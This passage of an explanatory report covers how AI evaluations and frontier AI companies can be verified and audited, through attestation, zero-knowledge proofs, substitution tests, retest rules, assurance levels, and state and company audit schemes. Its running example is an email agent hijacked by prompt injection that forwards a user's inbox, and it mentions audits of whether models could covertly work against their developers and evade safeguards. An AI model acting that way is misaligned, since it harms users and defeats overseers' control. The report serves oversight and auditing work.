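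The hardware can also fail, because a signature still looks valid if an attacker has extracted the key from the chip, as Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) explains. The article describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE that keeps weights encrypted until the hardware proves it is running approved software. The standard's 91 public tests use synthetic evidence and skip the GPU's cryptographic checks. Passing them shows that the program's logic works, but a builder still has to test the real machine.

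Other parts of the product may run outside the enclave. If MailAgent's model runs inside but its injection filter and send tool run on the vendor's ordinary servers, the vendor can replace either one without affecting the attestation. The signed list should cover every component the security claim depends on, or the certificate should list any it omits.

An attestation does not improve the test it covers. If an assessor sends 500 badly written attacks and none succeeds, the enclave will still correctly sign a result of 0 out of 500.

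### Proving the result with mathematics

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the assessor doesn't have to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them, much as a hash does. The developer runs the model on the test and computes a proof that the committed weights produced the answers. The assessor can check the proof without seeing the weights. A developer who used different weights could not, in practice, produce a proof that passed.

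*NanoZK* (2026) divides this work by layer, so many computers can share it. The developer proves each layer's calculation separately and publishes a hash of the values passed from each layer to the next. The assessor checks the proofs and compares the commitment with the one for the announced model.

Producing a proof takes much longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the existing system zkLLM on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and found that proving took 388 seconds and checking took 2.4 seconds. For a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter version, *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days for the proofs and another 23 days for the commitments. That estimate assumes the whole procedure is repeated for every token. A developer who already has the complete answer could in principle prove all its tokens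 together.

More recent timings are much shorter. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 15.7 seconds for 512 tokens on a model with 0.125 billion parameters and 130.6 seconds on one with 13 billion. If one such proof could cover each question and its answer, proving a 1,000-question test on the larger model would take about 36 hours. But this system was built to prove how a developer trained a model, and the timings include only the operations its proof covers, so proving an evaluation score could take longer. The largest commercial models are also probably far bigger than 13 billion parameters.

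Some protocols are faster but prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes one that needs only milliseconds, because it reveals the calculation along a path through the network instead of proving all of it. Its proofs also contain some of the weights, which a developer of a secret model may not accept.

A zero-knowledge proof hides the model from the assessor, but the developer still sees the test questions because it has to run the model on them. An assessor who relies on such a proof should therefore use each question only once.

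The same method could check the public service by sampling. Suppose a provider has to commit to every answer, and an assessor then picks answers at random and asks for proofs. If another model had written 10% of the answers, a sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The provider would produce only 29 proofs, instead of one for every customer.

### Checking a service from outside

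Outsiders can test a service without the provider's cooperation by comparing its answers with those of the model it claims to run. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single different answer doesn't show that the model was swapped, and the tester has to look for a pattern across many answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a provider that substitutes another model only part of the time. Such a provider might recognise test prompts and send them to the model it claims to run, so the prompts should look like ordinary traffic.

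Early tests were poor at detecting substituted models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined one that detected compression of a smaller model less than 20% of the time. When a substitute supplied a fifth of a larger model's answers, the detection rate was about 5%. The test was designed to wrongly flag honest services 5% of the time, so it did no better than chance.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, does considerably better. The tester runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it. An honest provider may use a different temperature or system prompt, which tends to shift all the scores together, so the method first adjusts for a shared shift. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising and raises an alarm if there are too many.

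The researchers built their test cases by mixing answers from the claimed model and a substitute. With 200 requests at the providers' default settings, the detection rates included:

| Claimed model | Substitute | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
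| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from a third-party provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows involve the same older model, so detection depends on how a provider runs the substitute as well as on which model it is. In the last case, the detection rate at 10% substitution stayed at zero even with twice as many requests.

Each check cost less than $0.16 in fees, and the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% across 26 honest services. At 6.9%, weekly checks of one service would produce three or four false alarms a year. An alarm is therefore a good reason to ask the provider for an attestation, but it isn't proof of fraud.

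*API-TAIL* has two further drawbacks for a security baseline. The tester needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra. The test also deliberately treats a changed system prompt as honest variation. That is reasonable for a customer checking that they got the model they paid for, but a new system prompt could make MailAgent much easier to hijack without the test flagging it.

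### When an update needs a new test

Certificates for ordinary software usually cover a specific version. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, a developer who changes a certified product writes an analysis of the effects. For a minor change, the certification body can extend the certificate without a new evaluation. A major change requires another evaluation, but the evaluators can reuse earlier results for unaffected parts.

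Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

It is harder to identify the unaffected parts of a language model. If a programmer changes MailAgent's calendar display, other engineers can trace which functions use that code. If the vendor trains the model to write more politely, the training may alter weights that also affect how it responds to a forged email. A retest rule should therefore assume that any change to the weights can affect any behaviour, while treating the surrounding code more like ordinary software. For MailAgent, the rule might look like this:

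| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or retrained weights | All behavioural tests |
| More compressed weights | All behavioural tests, on the compressed version |
| New system prompt or injection filter | The 500 attacks and a set of ordinary email tasks |
| New tool, such as a web browser | All behavioural tests, after revising the requirement to cover the tool |
| Change to the code that checks recipients | Tests or proof of that code |
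| New file format with identical weights | A check that the weights are the same |

The hashes make such a rule enforceable, because the vendor can't overlook a change or dismiss it as too small. The vendor would have to report any new hash and show which row of the table applies, rather than decide whether the update was "major", as under EN 304 223.

Small changes can add up. Suppose six updates each raise the attack success rate by 0.25 percentage points, taking it from 0.5% to 2%. A test of 500 emails would probably not reveal the difference between one version and the next. But the expected number of successful attacks rises from 2.5 to 10 between the first version and the last, which is much easier to detect. The assessor should compare each update with the last fully tested version, not just the previous one.

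Urgent repairs need an exception. If the vendor had to wait three weeks for a retest before fixing a flaw that attackers were already using, the rule would make customers less safe. The vendor could release the fix at once, mark the certificate as provisional and complete the tests within a fixed period.

A retest can also be necessary when the product has not changed. If researchers publish a new attack that works on similar agents, MailAgent's old result no longer supports the claim that it resists attackers who know current methods, even though every hash still matches.

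## Who checks compliance and how deeply

MailAgent's vendor, its customers and outside laboratories could all run the same 500 attacks, but readers would not trust their results equally. A test by the vendor is a *first-party* assessment. A test by the accountancy firm before it buys MailAgent is a *second-party* assessment, because the firm plans to use the product. A *third-party* assessment comes from someone who neither supplies the product nor plans to use it, such as an independent laboratory.

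The vendor knows MailAgent best and can test every version cheaply, but it wants the product to pass. The accountancy firm wants to know about weaknesses, but it usually can't inspect the product's internals and cares only about its own kind of work. A laboratory can run a test once so that a hundred customers don't have to repeat it, but it depends on the vendor for access and often for its fee.

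The label "third-party" doesn't indicate how much an assessor examined. For example, METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether attackers could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR did not try to assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

### Checking the checkers

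Accreditation helps buyers tell which laboratories are competent, since a vendor could hire a careless one. An accreditation body, usually a national one, checks that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial in a particular kind of work. Its experts read the laboratory's procedures, watch the staff carry out tests, and return at intervals. They judge testing laboratories against the standard ISO/IEC 17025 and product certifiers against ISO/IEC 17065. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, which helps a certificate from one country be accepted in another.

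Every accreditation has a limited scope. The Dutch Accreditation Council has accredited the testing company DEKRA to assess three categories of high-risk biometric AI, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. It would not cover MailAgent. The accreditation also doesn't make DEKRA a *notified body*, an organisation that an EU country has designated to carry out the third-party assessments the AI Act requires for some systems.

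Accreditation is most useful when there is an agreed test. There is no agreed procedure for attacking an email agent, so an accreditation expert would have little to compare the laboratory's work with. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, reports that the lack of technical standards for testing frontier capabilities can lead assessors to design their research inconsistently.

Laboratories in other fields take proficiency tests, in which they all measure the same sample and compare results. An accreditation body could similarly plant ten weaknesses in a copy of MailAgent and count how many each laboratory finds. A laboratory that found only three should not certify email agents, even if its paperwork is good.

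### The precedent of Common Criteria

In the 1990s, the Common Criteria scheme replaced separate American, Canadian and European schemes for evaluating IT products. The vendor writes a *security target*, a document listing the protections the product offers, the threats it should resist and the assumptions behind them. The vendor then hires an approved laboratory to check the product against this document. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

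The certificate may include an *evaluation assurance level*, from EAL1 to EAL7, which grades how deeply the laboratory examined the product. At EAL1, the laboratory mainly tests the product's functions against its documentation. At EAL4 it also studies the design and the source code, and at EAL7 the vendor has to supply mathematical proofs about the design. A higher level means better evidence that the product meets the claims in its security target, but those claims may be weak.

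Suppose MailAgent's security target claims only that users must log in with a password. A laboratory could examine the login system to EAL4 and correctly pass it. MailAgent could still forward a user's inbox to anyone who planted an instruction in an email.

Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002, but the requirements it met assumed that users were not hostile and that attempts to break in would be casual or accidental. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro objected that the certificate was therefore little evidence of security for a computer connected to the internet. It also came more than two and a half years after the product's release, when Microsoft was already selling its successor, Windows XP.

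About 30 countries recognise one another's certificates under the scheme, so a vendor doesn't have to repeat the whole evaluation in each of them. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that evaluations had helped vendors find and fix flaws, but that the American part of the scheme lacked good measures of its effectiveness. The scheme suits smart cards and security chips particularly well, because their designs change slowly and laboratories often examine them to EAL5 or above.

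Even a deep examination can miss a serious flaw. In 2017, researchers found that software in Infineon's security chips generated weak encryption keys, which let attackers calculate the secret keys. Some affected products were certified at EAL5 or above. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

In 2014, the member countries of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement limited their general duty to recognise each other's certificates to those up to EAL2. They made an exception for products that meet a shared *protection profile*, which sets the same security requirements for every product of a given type. A buyer can compare two such firewalls without first finding out what each vendor chose to claim. For AI, this suggests that grading audits by depth will not be enough unless they also cover the same claims.

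### Four levels for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Like the EALs, these levels grade the examination, so an auditor could conclude at a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The lead author works at AVERI, which took part in Google's double-blind pilot, and several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

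| Level | Duration | Typical access | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; a little internal information | No glaring problems in what the auditor saw; relies heavily on the company's statements |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; interviews across departments | Rests mainly on direct evidence, but assumes the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
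| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine anything and interview all relevant staff | Highly likely to be true; most concealment would come to light |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Should hold even if the company is determined to cheat |

When a company claims that it followed its own safety rules in releasing a model, an auditor at AAL-1 reads the rules and asks the managers whether they followed them. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, reads the record of the release decision, and checks that the tested model is the one customers use. Signed test results from secure hardware could help here. At AAL-3, the auditor watches the company make release decisions and checks how it used its computing power to find out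 whether it has secretly trained another large model. At AAL-4, the auditor would also test the hardware and the monitoring tools, in case the company had tampered with them.

The audit covers the company as a whole because a good result for one part can be misleading. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its public service well but leaves its model weights exposed. An auditor who examined only the public service would wrongly conclude that the company was secure.

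*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of publication. It estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Even $1 million is less than 2% of the estimated cost of training GPT-4, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a leading developer.

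miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, and that SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for eight days. METR had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These tests were at or below the low end of the time needed for AAL-1.

### Who chooses the auditor and what the auditor sees

Apart from the government's own testing under Executive Order 14409, most current and planned arrangements leave companies a large say in who examines them.

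| Arrangement | Who chooses or pays the assessor | Access | Criteria | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 813, AB 1405) | The company contracts with the auditor | Embedding auditors in companies is under study | State law and the company's internal standards | Details of registered auditors |
| Illinois (SB 315) | The developer has to arrange an audit | Set by law | State law, which requires each developer to have a safety framework | Set by law |
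| White House Accord | The company | Not specified | The company's own controls | No duty to publish |
| OpenAI's agreements | OpenAI chose four organisations | Selected models, data, code and staff | Questions agreed with each assessor | Reports, after a period for responsible disclosure |
| BSI's schemes | The customer buys the assessment | Technical documents or the finished product, depending on the scheme | The AI Act, performance measures or risk standards | Depends on the scheme; some lead to a certificate |
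| CERT-In's guidelines | The auditor must be on CERT-In's panel | Includes system logs | CERT-In's requirements | Not specified |

**California** regulates AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state AI law. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their objectivity. They also can't staff an audit with anyone who was responsible for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months.

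To register, an auditor submits business details, a description of its services and procedures, and any accreditations it holds. None of these requirements tests whether the auditor can find a flaw. SB 813 addresses this with a voluntary higher tier of *independent verification organisations*, which must demonstrate expertise to a state agency. Companies have some reason to hire one, because if someone sues over harm from a model, a court can consider the audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

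On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that moves the opening of the register to 2027. In the same order, he asked the agency for recommendations, by 16 November 2026, on placing these organisations inside frontier companies and on a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. He had earlier vetoed a 2024 bill that would have made developers build in a way to shut down their models (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*).

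An official could verify an off-switch only after someone had defined "off". It could mean stopping a single agent, every agent using a model, or the model itself. As with any stop command, the test would also need a time limit and some forged orders.

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on access, record-keeping and publication, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of how to license auditors.

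**The White House Accord**, which six companies signed in September 2026, describes four layers of control: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no auditor qualifications, testing methods or duty to publish results. The Cato Institute defends letting companies choose their auditors because this avoids the usual problems of government licensing. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks its public promise to have "robust" controls, but asks who would decide whether the controls are robust.

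**OpenAI** announced its agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each organisation will do:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
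- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Depending on the task, the assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, which is much more than outside testers usually get. But critics say the agreements fall far short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, and chooses which staff Apollo can speak to. METR's assessment is also narrower than METR had proposed.

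NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with other employees who approach it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

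Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but agrees that the company has not kept Altman's promise. Apollo's four months at OpenAI and the access to internal material resemble AAL-2, but an AAL-2 audit would cover company practices more broadly. OpenAI has instead commissioned four separate studies of particular questions. Their reports could be very informative about those questions without supporting a verdict on the company as a whole.

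BSI, the British Standards Institution, launched three schemes on 14 October. The first is a pilot that prepares makers of high-risk biometric systems for assessment under the AI Act, since BSI isn't yet a notified body. The second tests the performance of finished applications such as chatbots, including accuracy and toxicity. The third examines how a company manages a product's risks and leads to a certificate that refers to NIST's risk framework and the standard ISO/IEC 23894. Biometric Update warns that these services are not interchangeable. For example, MailAgent could do well in the performance test by summarising emails accurately, yet still obey an attacker's email.

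**CERT-In**, India's computer emergency response team, has published 107 pages of auditing guidelines. According to Mint, they sort AI systems into four tiers of criticality and require companies to report AI security breaches within six hours and keep logs for at least 180 days. However, they legally bind only the auditors on CERT-In's panel. Jibu Elias of the Mozilla Foundation expects little effect from non-binding rules, but an Indian official says large companies must pass these auditors' cybersecurity audits. If so, the guidelines could affect developers through their customers, much as EN 304 223 can through contracts.

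### A company's own rules or a common baseline

California's SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the approach behind this law, in which companies design their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims.

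An audit against such a framework measures something different from a test against a common baseline. Suppose two developers run the same adaptive attack test, and each has promised a maximum attack success rate in its own framework. The numbers are invented.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in its own framework | 20% | 1% |
| Measured attack success rate | 15% | 2% |
| Verdict against its own framework | Pass | Fail |
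| Verdict against a common limit of 5% | Fail | Pass |

Developer A followed its framework and Developer B did not, but B's system is much harder to attack. A customer who relied only on the framework audits would pick the weaker system. Over time, B would also learn to promise less in its framework to avoid failing audits.

The argument for starting with companies' own frameworks is that a common baseline could be wrong. Ziosi and colleagues warn that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. A law that fixed a set of jailbreak tests in 2024 might still reward developers for blocking attacks that nobody uses. Frameworks let companies try different methods and give governments evidence for later rules. The report also accepts that SB 53 should not be the final legislation on the subject.

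This is a good reason to keep the frameworks, but not to rely solely on audits against them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors both to verify the company's claims and to evaluate its practices against regulations and industry best practices. AB 1405 requires an audit report to describe whether the company adhered to its internal safety standards. Readers would need to see those standards, and ideally the measured results, to judge how meaningful that adherence is.

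### When the company pays the auditor

In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California lawmaker behind the state's auditor bills, says that evaluators' contracts with the companies they evaluate can create a conflict of interest. An auditor who publishes a damaging report may not get another contract. The company also controls access, which creates what NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls a "lopsided power dynamic".

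Supporters of audits reply that companies also pay their financial auditors. The Transparency Coalition argues that reputation keeps those auditors careful, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the need to protect its reputation didn't stop Andersen from approving those accounts, and its collapse came too late to help Enron's investors, though it may have made other auditors more careful.

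Rules can reduce the pressure on auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want a body that has government-approved standards and can revoke an auditor's accreditation, like the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit.

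The last proposal addresses the conflict most directly. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign the auditor. AB 1405's independence rules prevent some obvious conflicts, but an auditor who follows all of them may still want the developer to hire them again.

The company's influence over the report also matters. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. This is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use, but a report published after the fix should still describe the original flaw. Otherwise, readers could not tell a company that had no serious problems from one whose auditor found several.

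### Finding enough qualified auditors

The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) adds that most of the researchers who can evaluate these systems work for the companies that build them. Waiting periods for former employees make auditors more independent, but they also reduce the number of qualified people available.

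The investigation of July's Hugging Face attack shows the effect of a shortage of time and people. Three outside researchers spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

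The shortage of auditors may be manageable for frontier developers because there are few of them. If twelve companies each needed ten auditors for six months a year, the work would take 60 full-time people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could bring in specialists in fields such as biology or computer security, so not every auditing organisation would need every skill.

Ordinary products could include thousands of agents like MailAgent, so most would have to rely on automated tests and checks of ordinary code. Human red teams would test only the products that could do the most damage, and CERT-In's four tiers are one way to identify those products.

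### When people mistake a certificate for safety

A buyer who sees "independently audited" on a website may not ask what the auditor examined. In 2008, researchers at Cambridge University showed that criminals could tap two widely used card payment terminals with simple tools, including a paper clip. The terminals had gone through what the British payments industry called a Common Criteria evaluation, but they had no Common Criteria certificate. The evaluation reports were secret, so a shopkeeper could not find out what the evaluators had tested.

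People can misread AI audits in a similar way. The Cato Institute writes that audits under the White House Accord would assure the public that companies meet "the highest standards of care". The accord doesn't contain such standards, so an auditor could check only whether a company's controls work as the company intended.

Defenders of certificates can reply that the alternative is usually the company's own word. An AAL-1 audit that finds no glaring problems is better evidence than that, and preparing for it may lead a company to fix things it had neglected. The Common Criteria evaluations had this benefit even when their certificates were easy to misunderstand.

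Better wording would prevent some of the misreading. A certificate for MailAgent could read: "Version 2.3 met its limit of 5 successful attacks in 500 under a 120-hour adaptive test. The laboratory did not examine the vendor's protection of the model weights. The vendor paid for the test. This certificate expires after six months or when any listed component changes." A buyer concerned about the security of the weights could see immediately that the laboratory had not assessed it.
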